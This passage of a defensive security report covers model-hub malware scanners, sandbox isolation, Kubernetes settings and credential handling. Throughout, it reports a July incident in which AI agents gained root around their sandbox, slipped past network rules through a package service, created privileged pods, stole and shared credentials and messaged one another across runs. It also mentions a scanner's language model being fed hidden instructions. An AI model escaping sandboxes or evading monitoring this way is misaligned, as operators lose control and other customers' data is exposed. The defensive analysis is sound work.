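Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the company runs every file through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, each time a user changes a repository. ClamAV doesn't detect pickle attacks, so a second scanner lists the functions that each pickle file imports, without loading the file. Two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog, also scan model files, and another scan looks for leaked credentials.

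Visitors see the scan results next to each file. For a pickle, the page lists the imported functions and highlights any that look suspicious. If a scanner flags even one file as unsafe, the repository carries a warning. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, which can take a few minutes, or the scan may have failed. Visitors can therefore see files before scanning finishes. Holding a new file back until then would delay its uploader by only those few minutes.

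Hugging Face warns that the pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final check to the user, but the scan's labels don't make that check easy. In the popular repositories that Qin and colleagues studied, 8,859 pickle files had a valid scan result and 685 had none. The scan labelled 5,840 files "safe", 2,998 (about a third) "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found no malicious behaviour. Attacks are probably rarest in popular repositories, so an "unsafe" label on an obscure upload may need to be taken more seriously.

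Digregorio and colleagues tested the scanners with Hugging Face's permission, several weeks after the flaws in Keras and Skops had become public. They uploaded seven malicious files and four harmless ones. The Hub labelled four of the malicious files "unsafe" and two "safe", while the seventh stayed in a queue and never got a label. It also labelled two of the harmless files "unsafe".

The two wrong "safe" labels were for Skops files, which none of the scanners supported. The Hub displays the most severe result that any scanner returns. This rule works well when one scanner catches what the others miss, but when no scanner supports a file's format, the Hub labels the file "safe" without it having been checked. "Not scanned" would have been more accurate. In another case, the pickle scanner missed a malicious pickle because it relied on the file's name to identify the format. A platform should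 identify the format from the file's contents.

These tests date from 2025, and the companies may have improved their scanners since. But 39 of the 53 people in the survey said a hub with scanners would make them more comfortable loading a shared model, so a scanner that wrongly labels a model "safe" can do harm.

### How accurate the scanners are

Most scanners look for names of dangerous functions, and honest models use some of the same functions. JFrog gives the example of a test file whose name announced that it was benign and that any detection would be a false alarm. The scanners on the Hub at the time flagged it anyway. (JFrog was promoting its own scanner, which it says reduces such errors.)

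In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) compared seven tools on a published set of 84 malicious and 252 benign files. One was their own ModelShield, which loads and runs each model while recording its requests to the operating system. It raises an alarm only if those requests together make up a harmful action, such as reading a secret file and then sending data to an outside address.

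| Tool | How it judges a file | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Benign files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of dangerous functions | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Lists of dangerous and safe functions | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Dangerous functions and known flaws | 82 | 91 |
| PickleBall | Functions that each library needs | 84 | 51 |
| Fickling | Short list of safe functions | 2 | 252 |
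| DynaHug | Runs the file and compares it with normal models | 84 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Runs the file and looks for harmful actions | 47 | 0 |

DynaHug's perfect detection is worthless here because it flagged every file it scanned. ModelShield's 37 misses are partly a matter of definition. In 23 of them, the payload ran but did nothing harmful, typically just printing a message. One file was harmless and mislabelled, four were broken or incomplete, and nine needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked. The last nine are the worrying ones because such files could work on a victim's computer.

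Fickling's poor detection rate should be treated with some caution, because another test on mostly the same malicious files found almost the opposite. Qin and colleagues tested it on 959 benign and 92 malicious models, and 83 of the malicious ones came from the published set that Ali and Case used. Fickling missed only 1.2% of the malicious models it managed to scan, although it again flagged nearly all the benign ones. Ali and Case attribute its poor detection in their own test to crashes and to archives it couldn't read. Since two careful teams got such different results for one tool, differences of a few percentage points between scanners probably mean little.

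False alarm rates also depend on the test set. PickleScan wrongly flagged 6% of the benign files in the first study and 28.7% in the second, which included many recent, popular models. A platform should therefore measure a scanner on its own uploads before relying on a published figure.

Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, follows a pickle's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then asks a language model whether the result looks like an attack. It caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged about seven of the 959 benign ones, taking 4.2 seconds per model on average. This is the best result of any tool in either study, though the researchers built both the scanner and the benchmark, and chose nine of the attacks because they exposed gaps in existing scanners. The results depend heavily on the language model, and DITTO missed 24 attacks when GPT-4.1-nano replaced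 the default. An attacker might hide instructions to the language model in the file. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but that is weak evidence that it would withstand repeated attempts.

### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 repositories, of which 100 are malicious. Its scanner catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will raise 99 true alarms and, from the remaining 999,900 repositories, 9,999 false ones. A reviewer will find that only about one in 102 flagged repositories is malicious, even though the scanner is excellent by the standards of the studies above.

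Ali and Case ran four conventional scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face. Together they flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed eight of these as malicious, or about one in 71. ModelShield caught five of the eight. Two of the other three crashed before their payload ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

The rate of attacks is uncertain. ModelShield found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026, or about one in 2,600. Ali and Case call only two of these real-world malware. They found none among 40,000 models on two other platforms. An earlier study that they cite found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. According to Digregorio and colleagues, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories by April 2025 and reported unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. That rate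 is many times higher, but most of the findings are probably risky features rather than attacks.

Even a better scanner would raise many false alarms. At DITTO's rate of 0.7%, the imaginary platform would still get about 7,000. A second scanner could re-check the flagged repositories, which would cut 9,999 false alarms to about 100 if the two scanners' mistakes were unrelated. But scanners that rely on similar lists of dangerous functions tend to make the same mistakes.

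Restricting formats reduces false alarms by reducing the number of repositories that need scanning. If only 9.3% of the million repositories used pickle, as in Qin and colleagues' sample, and the rest used formats that needed no such scan, the 1% error rate would yield about 930 false alarms. This would cut the reviewers' work by nine-tenths without improving the scanner. The saving would be smaller if less popular repositories use pickle more often, which seems likely.

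Running models is also slower than reading them. ModelShield took 17.8 seconds per model on average (the median was 12.3), so one copy can process about 4,856 a day. That is practical for new uploads, but Ali and Case limited each file to 5 gigabytes, which excludes many large models. A platform could sensibly run the quick scanners on everything, then run the slow one on whatever they flag and on a random sample of the rest to find out what the quick scanners miss.

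### The fake OpenAI repository

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that detects personal information in text. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a repository on the Hub that imitated it under a similar name. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository's description was almost word for word the same as OpenAI's but added an instruction to download the repository and run a script. On Windows the script led to a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

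The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer counted about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but calls both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its evidence is strongest for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names that fit two machine-generated patterns. It gives no such breakdown for the downloads, but an average of nearly four a second is hard to believe for a repository that was unknown the day before. Even a real download infected a computer only if the user also ran the script on Windows, so news coverage that repeats the download count could easily exaggerate the number of victims. Nobody has published how many people ran the script.

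The script fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it, and that command downloaded the rest of the malware, including the password-stealing program. A scanner that examined every byte of the repository would have found a short loader and a web address, but not that program. The attacker could also replace the program at any time without touching the repository. The Hub's malware scan starts when a repository changes, so such a replacement would not trigger a new scan.

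Running the model wouldn't have helped much either. ModelShield loads models through their usual libraries on Linux, but this attack came from a separate script that failed silently on any system except Windows. The final program also checked for signs that it was running in a virtual machine, as malware often does to avoid analysis.

Few legitimate models need a script that downloads text from a public site and executes it, so a repository containing one justifies a human review. A new account whose repository closely copies the description of a well-known organisation's model also justifies one. Because likes are easy to fake, a platform could also require a review before any repository from an unknown account enters the trending list. Only a small number of repositories would need this review, and a missed attack in one of them would reach the most people.

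### Taking a file down

The Hacker News (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had disabled access to the fake repository. Fast removal matters because downloads begin almost at once. Ali and Case detected one malicious model within an hour of its upload, but the Hub had already counted 126 downloads, some of them probably automated. Another model, which gave its author remote control of the victim's machine, stayed up for three days before they found it.

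When Hugging Face's scanner flags a file, the company advises the owner to remove it, and the repository then appears as safe again. This is reasonable if the owner made an honest mistake. But deleting a file from the latest version normally leaves it in the repository's history, so the platform must block the earlier versions that contain it too. It must also delete previews and converted copies, while keeping one sealed copy as evidence.

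The next step is to search for related uploads. HiddenLayer found six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April, with the same web address and a nearly identical loader. If the platform had identified one of those in April, searching new uploads for that address could have caught the fake Privacy Filter on arrival.

The takedown didn't help people who had already run the script. HiddenLayer advises them to wipe the affected computer and replace every credential stored on it, using a clean computer. A platform that keeps download records can warn the accounts that downloaded the files, but it can't reach anyone who downloaded them without logging in.

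## Isolating code that strangers supply

Every hosted application and every disposable environment for opening untrusted files needs a boundary. To choose a boundary, an operator has to know what the program inside shares with other programs on the same machine, because a flaw in anything shared may let that program escape.

### Four kinds of boundary

Programs reach the disk and the network through system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel. In an ordinary container, a stranger's program makes these calls directly to the host machine's shared kernel. Linux can hide other programs' files from the container, limit its memory and block some system calls, but each blocked call breaks some software. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. A platform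 that accepts any program therefore can't block many.

gVisor, which Google developed, places a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel runs in user space, meaning that it has no more privilege than an ordinary program. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. For some, such as reading a file, it makes its own request to the host, but it never passes the original call through. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*, a 2025 paper of that title, rates gVisor's isolation below full virtualization because it still relies on the host's operating system. gVisor also lacks some system calls, so it runs fewer programs than Docker, the most familiar container software.

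A microVM has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualization hardware separates it from the host. Even after taking full control of that kernel, a hostile program can escape only through a flaw in the virtual machine monitor, the program that supplies the microVM's virtual disk and network card, or in the part of the host kernel that supports it. Firecracker, the monitor Amazon Web Services (AWS) wrote for its service that runs customers' short programs, has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a general-purpose alternative. Kata Containers runs ordinary containers inside lightweight virtual machines.

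Moore and Zenla (2025) point out in *Goldilocks Isolation* that a flaw in the host's kernel can still affect microVMs, because Firecracker and Kata commonly depend on a component of the Linux kernel. They cite research that attacked both by making the host carry out operations on the microVM's behalf. Agache and colleagues argue that this risk is limited because the monitor mostly uses busy, well-tested parts of the kernel, where an earlier study found only 3% of kernel bugs.

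If a machine is dedicated to one customer, a kernel flaw on it exposes only that customer's work. The machine still shares a network, and usually the cluster's control system, with other machines.

| Boundary | Shared with neighbours | What one flaw could expose | Start-up time | CPU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container (Docker) | The host's kernel | The node and every container on it | 0.57 s | 368 |
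| gVisor | The host's kernel, through a narrower set of requests | gVisor's own limited access to the host; the node if a second flaw follows | 0.68 s | 367 |
| Kata | The host's virtualization software | The node, if the flaw is in that software | 1.91 s | 367 |
| Firecracker | The host's virtualization software | The node, if the flaw is in that software | 2.42 s | 184 |
| Dedicated machine | Network and control system | One customer's work, or the cluster if the flaw is in the control system | Not tested | Not tested |

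### Start-up time and overhead

The times and scores in the table come from Moore and Zenla, who averaged five runs on one eight-core server with the container images already on its disk. A higher CPU score is better. Moore and Zenla sell a rival product, Edera, which took 1.12 seconds to start in its main configuration.

Firecracker's developers give a much shorter startup time, under 125 milliseconds, but they timed the microVM only until it reached the application's code. Moore and Zenla also counted the time taken to set up a container inside it. They think Firecracker's CPU score was low because their container tool used the four assigned processors badly. Kata's score supports this explanation, because Kata also runs a virtual machine and almost matched Docker.

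gVisor's cost depends heavily on the program. Engineers at the Chinese financial-technology company Ant, in a post that gVisor (2021) published, put the cost of intercepting a system call at about 800 nanoseconds, against 70 for a native call. But most programs spend little of their time on system calls. After Ant had tuned its setup, 70% of its applications ran with less than 1% overhead and another 25% with less than 3%. In Moore and Zenla's web-server test, by contrast, gVisor took 220 milliseconds and Docker 15. According to gVisor's *Production guide*, programs that mostly use the disk or network slow down, while those that mostly compute barely do. Converting a dataset involves both, so a platform would have to measure its own workers.

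Firecracker needs less than 5 megabytes of extra memory per microVM, which is under 4% of a 128-megabyte job, the smallest that Agache and colleagues describe. Its developers removed support for graphics processors (GPUs), which many models need to answer requests at a useful speed. A platform that serves models on GPUs would need another virtual machine monitor or a dedicated machine. Wiz, a cloud security company, found that AI service providers tend to run customers' models in containers.

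A carelessly configured microVM can be less secure than a well-run container, so a ranking of isolation boundaries can't show how safe a particular product is. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents, cautions that security depends on the implementation as well as the design.

### Settings that undo the boundary

In Kubernetes, a pod's description states which powers it gets, and a few settings can cancel most of its isolation.

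A program in a privileged pod has nearly all the powers of the node's administrator, so it hardly needs to exploit a kernel flaw. A pod can also mount files from the host, which makes part of the node's disk visible inside the container. If that part holds other pods' credentials, the program can read them, and if the mount allows writing, the program may be able to change software that the node runs. The July agents created a privileged pod that mounted files from the host.

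A service account is the identity that a pod uses to send requests to the cluster's control system. If that identity has broad rights, a program in the pod can read secrets or start new pods elsewhere. A microVM doesn't prevent this, because the program can stay inside it and send requests with a valid credential, which the control system will carry out.

Containers in the same pod share a network. A platform that runs its own trusted helper in the same pod as a stranger's program may expose the helper's traffic, even though the two have separate files and processes.

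A worker that makes dataset previews needs none of these powers. Turning them off takes almost no effort, but somebody has to do it for every pod, including ones that an engineer creates in a hurry.

### How admission controls refuse unsafe pods

Admission controls automate that check. When someone requests a new pod, Kubernetes first determines who they are and whether they may create pods. The admission controls then inspect the pod's description and can reject the pod before it starts.

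Kubernetes comes with three levels of rules for pods. The privileged level permits everything. The baseline level refuses privileged pods, host mounts and use of the node's network. The restricted level also requires programs to run without administrator rights and to give up nearly all special powers. Operators choose a level for each namespace, a named part of a cluster. To find legitimate pods that a level would break, they can first have Kubernetes report violations without refusing anything.

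None of the levels limits a service account's rights. An operator needs a separate rule for that, such as one that rejects any pod in the untrusted namespace that requests a service-account token.

Admission controls examine pods when someone creates or changes them, so an unsafe pod that is already running stays up. An intruder with root on a node can start programs there without going through the control system. Anyone with an administrator's credential can also change the rules, which is a good reason to keep that credential away from everyday tools. Hugging Face deployed "stricter admission controls" after the July intrusion, but its disclosure doesn't specify which pods they block.

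### Separate nodes and clusters

If a worker that opens strangers' files shares a node with the service that issues access tokens, an intruder who escapes the worker's pod can also reach that service. Kubernetes lets operators reserve nodes for designated pods, so an intruder who escapes from an untrusted job finds only other untrusted jobs on that node. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) recommends this kind of separation and least privilege for processing workers.

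Different customers' jobs still share a reserved node, and the cluster's control system still manages all the reserved nodes. Giving each customer a separate node solves the first problem. Solving the second requires a separate cluster for untrusted work, with its own control system and administrator credentials. In July a shared connector gave the agents access to several clusters, so dividing the machines provided less protection than it should have. More clusters also mean more control systems to update and monitor, and a small team may be able to run two well but not ten.

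### What Wiz reached in 2024

In April 2024 Wiz described what its researchers had reached from inside Hugging Face. They uploaded a private model in pickle format that ran their code when loaded, then asked the platform to serve it. At the time, Hugging Face would serve pickle models even if its scanner had marked them as dangerous.

The code ran in a pod on a shared cluster. The pod could reach the cloud metadata service, which let it take on the node's identity. The researchers used that identity to list the cluster's pods and read secrets. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have gained access to other customers' models.

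The researchers also tested Spaces. A running Space was tightly confined, but the step that builds it, which also runs the uploader's code, was not. The build had access to an internal store of container images that served other customers. The researchers could have overwritten any image in the store, and so replaced the program behind someone else's Space.

Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit. It kept pickle because so many people use the format, and said it had "significantly" segmented the areas where models run. It also began using Wiz's products to find vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes, so both companies had a commercial reason to present the episode as a success.

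Wiz had advised blocking pods from the metadata service. More than two years later, pods that processed datasets could still reach it, and the July agents used that access. The earlier fix may have covered only the clusters that served models. An operator who learns of such a weakness in one service should check all its services for it.

Wiz's second case was Replicate, another company that runs customers' models. *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how Wiz's researchers uploaded a container whose code gave them control inside their own pod. But the pod wasn't privileged, so they couldn't easily reach the node, and it had no service account for contacting the control system.

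However, the researchers' container shared a network with a trusted helper that Replicate placed in the same pod. The helper had an open, unencrypted connection to a queue holding many customers' requests. Because the researchers' container also had extra network privileges, they could read the traffic on that connection and insert commands into it. They tested this on a request from another of their own accounts, reading its input and changing its result. An attacker could have done the same to paying customers' requests.

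nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke (2024), in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, tell Replicate's side. The company knew that it had to encrypt this traffic but thought the containers' network isolation gave it more time. It had missed that the two containers shared a network. On 2 February, less than 24 hours after Wiz suggested it, Replicate removed the special network powers from all model containers. Since 20 February it has encrypted all internal traffic from model pods. It found no evidence that anyone besides Wiz had exploited the flaw.

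### One flaw at several providers

In 2025 Wiz published details of a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. The flaw affected much of the industry. The toolkit runs on the host while a container is still starting, before all of the container's restrictions apply. It checked file locations before using them, but a hostile container image could change what they pointed to in between and so gain access to the host's files. Wiz confirmed that the flaw also affected gVisor, although taking full control of the host was harder there. Nvidia's first patch was incomplete, and version 1.17.4 closed the remaining gap.

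In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) describe what the flaw exposed at two providers. At Replicate, it gave them access to a node, where they found the password to the central queue. The encryption that Replicate had added in 2024 couldn't protect the queue from someone who had its password. At DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, the node held powerful cluster credentials that let them see 727 nodes and reach customers' secrets, models and source code.

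According to a summary of another talk by the same researchers, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025), the flaw also affected Microsoft's Azure Container Instances but gave them no access to other customers there. The consequences of the same escape therefore varied greatly with what was on the node. The summary also mentions that Replicate detected the attack.

Azure's result fits a description by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which says that each customer's pod in Azure Container Instances runs on a virtual machine that no other customer uses. Yet Unit 42 had also found an attack there that began with a container escape and crossed into other customers' accounts, because the separate virtual machines were still nodes in a shared cluster.

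The problem also occurs outside AI services and customer-supplied containers. In *GatewayToHeaven*, Amiad reports that a flaw in Apigee, a Google Cloud service for managing APIs, let one customer read and write another's data (CVE-2025-13292).

Ben-Sasson and Riancho conclude that containers should never be the only barrier. They recommend virtualization or safer container technology such as gVisor, although the flaw got past gVisor. For GPU work, it is safer to run both the container and the toolkit inside a virtual machine. If the toolkit then exposes its host, the attacker reaches the virtual machine rather than the physical server.

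### What platforms publish about their isolation

AWS documents its boundary in unusual detail. It has published Firecracker's design and source code, and Agache and colleagues name the services that use it. *SideKernel* reports that E2B and Vercel Sandbox, two commercial services that run agents' code, also use microVMs. Some of what outsiders know about Google's arrangements comes from security researchers. Unit 42 found that the clusters and service accounts behind Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and serving models, are kept in special projects that Google owns.

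Replicate's 2024 post lists containers, network isolation and a rule that model code takes instructions from a trusted helper. It doesn't mention a separate kernel for each customer.

Hugging Face has published less. It did not name the type of boundary around a Space or a processing worker in its 2024 reply to Wiz or its disclosure of 16 July 2026. A customer with a private model would also want to know whether Spaces and dataset workers share nodes, and whether free and paid users do. The Wiz researchers worked out much of the layout during their tests, so withholding these details may hinder attackers only a little. AWS has been open about Firecracker, which suggests that a platform can name its boundary without weakening it.

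### OpenAI's move to virtual machines

Before the July incident, OpenAI gave each test or training run its own container and controlled the network separately. But on 9 July, two agents gained root in the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's network rules blocked a direct connection from the virtual machine to the internet, but the second agent got around them through a service that supplied software packages.

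OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. It has added two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, so defeating the first doesn't automatically defeat the second. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. The last change matters as much as the virtual machines, because the package service would have offered a way out of a microVM too.

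OpenAI doesn't name the virtualization software or give the added cost, and outsiders can't yet judge how well the new arrangement works. It also serves far fewer customers in its own test environment than a public platform does on its free tier.

### What stronger isolation costs per job

Free hosting earns money only indirectly, so an operator may object that it can't afford a virtual machine for every stranger's file. *Sandlock* (2026) raises a similar objection about short jobs, arguing that a container or microVM can be excessive for a Python program that runs for 50 milliseconds.

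If a server costs $4 an hour and runs 32 jobs at once, each job costs about $0.000035 per second. The table below adds Moore and Zenla's start-up times to a job that takes either 10 seconds or 50 milliseconds. The estimate for a dedicated machine is based on each job occupying the whole server for one minute, including the time to clean it afterwards.

| Boundary | One million 10-second jobs | One million 50-millisecond jobs |
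|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | $367 | $22 |
| gVisor | $371 | $26 |
| Kata | $414 | $68 |
| Firecracker | $431 | $86 |
| Dedicated machine | $66,667 | $66,667 |

Firecracker costs $64 more than containers per million jobs, whether the jobs are longer or very short. That adds 17.5% to the bill for the longer jobs and makes the very short ones about four times as expensive as in a container, consistent with *Sandlock*'s objection. Opening all 500,000 datasets on the Hub once, at 10 seconds each, would cost about $32 more in Firecracker than in containers, whereas a dedicated machine for every file is unaffordable.

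This estimate leaves out some larger expenses. Firecracker and Kata need the processor's virtualization features, which aren't available on many rented cloud machines, so the platform may have to rent whole physical servers. Moore and Zenla put these at more than $4 an hour on AWS, compared with less than $0.01 for the smallest virtual machine, though the physical server is also far bigger. Paying engineers to set up and maintain the system probably also costs more than the extra computing time.

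For applications that run all day, start-up time hardly matters, but memory does. If all of the Hub's 1 million applications ran at once, Firecracker's 5 megabytes each would add up to 5 terabytes, or the memory of about five large servers. Packing many mostly idle applications onto one machine is harder. gVisor's developers argue that it suits this better because its memory use can grow and shrink, while a conventional virtual machine reserves a fixed amount.

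A platform can reduce the start-up overhead of short jobs by running many of one uploader's files in the same microVM and then destroying it. With 100 files, the start-up time per file falls from 2.4 seconds to 0.024. A hostile file could tamper with the rest of the batch, but all of those files come from the same uploader. The platform can also start microVMs in advance so that nobody waits for them to start. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents, isolates jobs more strictly by giving each one its own Firecracker microVM, on the grounds that these start fast enough.

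An ordinary container is adequate for the platform's own code when it handles the platform's own data, but anything that runs a stranger's code or parses a stranger's file should have at least a microVM or gVisor. Moore and Zenla object to such tiers because organisations tend to reserve strong isolation for a few critical programs and leave most of the others open to container escapes. The July intrusion partly supports their objection. The dataset worker was Hugging Face's own program, so an operator who assigned tiers by who wrote the code would have run it in an ordinary container. The tier should depend on who controls the input and what the program could reach if it were compromised.

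Isolating GPU applications costs more because GPUs are scarce and hard to share safely. A platform could let free users run ordinary applications in microVMs at any time but make them queue for a GPU machine. It would give each machine to one account at a time and wipe it before the next account uses it.

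## Keeping credentials away from untrusted code

Isolation doesn't stop a program from using a valid credential. OpenAI reports that in July, a compromised dataset worker needed only its own cluster identity to read the secret for the connector to other clusters. An operator can look for such excessive permissions in advance by mapping which credentials give access to others.

### Drawing an access map

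To make the map, the operator lists the identities, meaning every person, program or machine that can log in to something. The operator draws an arrow from one identity to another wherever someone who controls the first could obtain the second's credentials, then follows the arrows from the least trusted worker to see whether any chain reaches the database.

Suppose a small platform has six identities: a preview worker that opens strangers' files, the node it runs on, a billing job on the same node, a deployment tool that installs new software, a token service that issues users' access tokens, and a database administrator able to read and change every record. An audit finds six arrows between them.

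| From | To | Reason for the arrow | After the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview worker | Node | Pods can reach the cloud metadata service | Cut |
| Preview worker | Deployment tool | An old token is still in the worker's settings | Cut |
| Node | Billing job | The node can fetch the secrets of the pods it runs | Remains |
| Billing job | Database administrator | The job logs in with the administrator's password | Remains |
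| Deployment tool | Database administrator | The tool stores the password for upgrades | Remains |
| Deployment tool | Token service | The tool can read the signing key | Remains |

At first, an intruder in the worker can obtain the credentials of all five other identities. The intruder can reach the database administrator in two steps through the deployment tool, or in three through the node and the billing job. Removing only one of the worker's arrows leaves the other path open, so the operator removes both. The intruder can then no longer obtain any other identity's credentials.

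Cutting the two arrows that end at the administrator instead would still have left a path from the worker to the token service, and anyone with that service's signing key can impersonate any user. With the remaining arrows, an intruder who escapes the worker's microVM through a software flaw reaches the node, two steps from the database. The next improvement would be to give the billing job its own database account.

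It is easy to overlook that anyone who can change a program's code can use its credentials. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* describes an attacker who found cloud keys in a public storage folder. The keys belonged to a user with limited permissions, but that user could edit an existing function, and the attacker made the function create new administrator keys. The attacker had full control in under ten minutes and went on to use 19 identities.

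Other arrows on the map represent permissions that are no longer needed. Qubole, a data-processing service, had permission to enter its customers' cloud accounts. Between 14 and 26 October 2026, attackers with two stolen Qubole identities used that permission to enter the accounts of dozens of companies, according to Wiz's findings in Playtech's *Hackerii au furat date de la zeci de companii*. Some of those companies no longer used the access but had never removed it. An operator should therefore generate the map from the actual settings of the cluster and the cloud, because a map drawn from memory will leave out forgotten permissions.

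### Secrets in a worker's environment

Programs often receive passwords as environment variables, which are settings the operating system gives a program when it starts. Any code in the program can read all of them, which is how the file-reading flaw in July exposed production credentials.

Hosted services have also exposed their customers' secrets. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-59434* describes a flaw in Flowise Cloud, a service for building applications on language models. Until Flowise fixed it in August 2025, any free-tier user could read other customers' environment variables, including their OpenAI keys and cloud credentials.

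Vercel, which hosts web applications, let customers mark variables as sensitive but left unmarked ones readable to anyone with enough internal access. An intruder took over an employee's account through an outside AI tool, got into the company's systems and decrypted the unmarked variables (Vercel, 2026). Trend Micro (2026) argues that this storage model made the damage worse. A platform should treat every variable as secret unless the customer chooses otherwise.

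It is better to divide the job so that the untrusted part needs no password. Moving the password to a secrets store, a service that keeps passwords encrypted and releases them to authorised programs, isn't enough on its own, because hostile code inside the worker can fetch any password the worker can. For automated builds that outsiders can trigger, CircleCI's *Security advisory* recommends running the step that publishes a package, which needs the publishing token, in a separate job that outsiders can't start.

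A preview service can do the same. To preview the biologist's bird table, a trusted program could copy the file into the disposable environment and collect the result, so the worker would need no credential.

### Workload identity and the metadata service

Some programs need to log in to other services. Workload identity lets them prove their identity without a stored password that someone could leave in a settings file. The cluster gives the program's pod a short-lived signed statement that names the pod's service account. The pod presents this statement to the cloud, which checks the signature and returns a temporary credential with the permissions the operator chose for that account.

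Hostile code in the pod can make the same request, so the permissions must still be narrow. The operator must also be careful about which identities the cloud trusts. tl;dr sec summarises research by Tal Skverer of Astrix Security on build services, including GitHub Actions and GitLab CI, that issue identities for all their customers. Attackers can claim a name that a previous customer gave up, and a cloud account that still trusts the name will let them in. Trusting a permanent account number instead of a reusable name avoids this.

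Workload identity achieves little if the pod can also get the node's credentials from the cloud metadata service. The operator should block that service for every pod by default, using a network rule set outside the pod, where the pod's code can't change it. Programs that relied on the node's credentials will stop working, so each needs its own workload identity first. This work may be one reason operators leave such access open for years.

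The block on the metadata service should cover the platform's ordinary web applications as well as the workers that handle untrusted files. In Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*, Amazon's researchers describe attackers' agents that tried to make exposed AI applications contact the metadata service for them. The attackers didn't need to run code in a pod to do this. They only needed to find an application that would fetch an address they chose.

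### Brokers

A hosted application may need to call a paid model with its owner's key. A broker, a separate program that holds the key, can make the call for it. The application sends the broker a request without the key. The broker checks which application sent the request and whether the owner allows it, adds the key, forwards the request to the model provider and returns the answer.

If an attacker takes over the application, they can send requests through the broker for as long as they control it, so the broker should limit the number and cost of requests. But they can't copy the key and sell it, and their access ends when the platform shuts the application down.

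A broker can leak keys if its users control where it sends them. MLflow, an open-source package for managing machine-learning work, includes a broker for model providers. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4035*, versions before 3.11.0 let a user select one of the server's own secrets and have the broker send it to an address the user chose. Default installations didn't require the user to log in. A broker should store a fixed destination with each secret and send the secret only there.

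Some products give a program the secret only when it needs it, instead of keeping the secret in a broker. The password manager 1Password does this for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OffSeq's *1Password Teams With OpenAI to Stop AI Coding Agents From Leaking Credentials* explains that the credential exists only in the memory of an authorised process and stays out of prompts and code. This is much safer than keeping long-term credentials in readable files, which Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes in software that connects models to outside services. However, hostile code inside the authorised process could still copy the credential, so this method suits a company's own agents better than strangers' applications.

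A broker also collects many keys in one place, which attracts thieves. The attackers in Amazon's report preferred brokers that stored keys for several model providers. Their agents tested the stolen keys and pooled the working ones to pay for the models that carried out further thefts, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. A platform should run its broker on different nodes from untrusted code. Splitting customers among several brokers would limit the loss from any one break-in.

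### One credential for each task

Okta's *Threat Research* defines a shared secret as one that more than one user or place has, and a static secret as one that lasts a long time. In OpenAI's own test environment, many workloads shared one credential for the internal service that supplied software packages. The credential let agents in unrelated runs write notes to one another without exploiting any flaw, and on 26 June they combined it with a flaw in the service to become administrators. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to exchange messages through the same service. Separate credentials should have come with tighter limits on what the service allowed.

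Ideally, each task gets a credential that covers only that task. If the preview worker needs one, the platform could issue a credential that lets it read the bird table and write one preview, and that expires after ten minutes. An attacker who uploaded a hostile file to steal that credential would gain access only to that file.

A credential can also have limits on where it works and how often. The Columbus Post reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, investigated an attack using a stolen token that covered a whole account and had neither limit. The attackers made about 400 requests for database copies in an hour, though Cloudflare didn't confirm that any succeeded. Limiting the addresses where the token worked would have made it useless on an outside server. This would have been less effective against the July agents, which could send requests from machines inside Hugging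 Face.

### How long a stolen credential stays useful

Four recent thefts show roughly how short-lived credentials have to be. Two are listed in the event table in OpenAI's report. In the first, a Hugging Face worker disclosed its credentials at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and an agent shared them with the other agents 26 minutes later. In the second, agents extracted a key for the company's VPN at 20:18 that evening and used it to enrol the hijacked application at Modal 26 hours and 41 minutes later.

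Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes two more cases, which Wiz traced after thieves took companies' keys from a hosting platform in autumn 2026. In both, somebody tested the key with a single request 30 minutes after the theft. One key then received between 14 and 120 calls a day until the fourth day, when about 800,000 calls arrived within 30 hours. The other went unused for seven days and then received about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. At list prices, the two cases cost more than $100,000.

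| Stolen credential | Time until use | One-hour limit | One-day limit |
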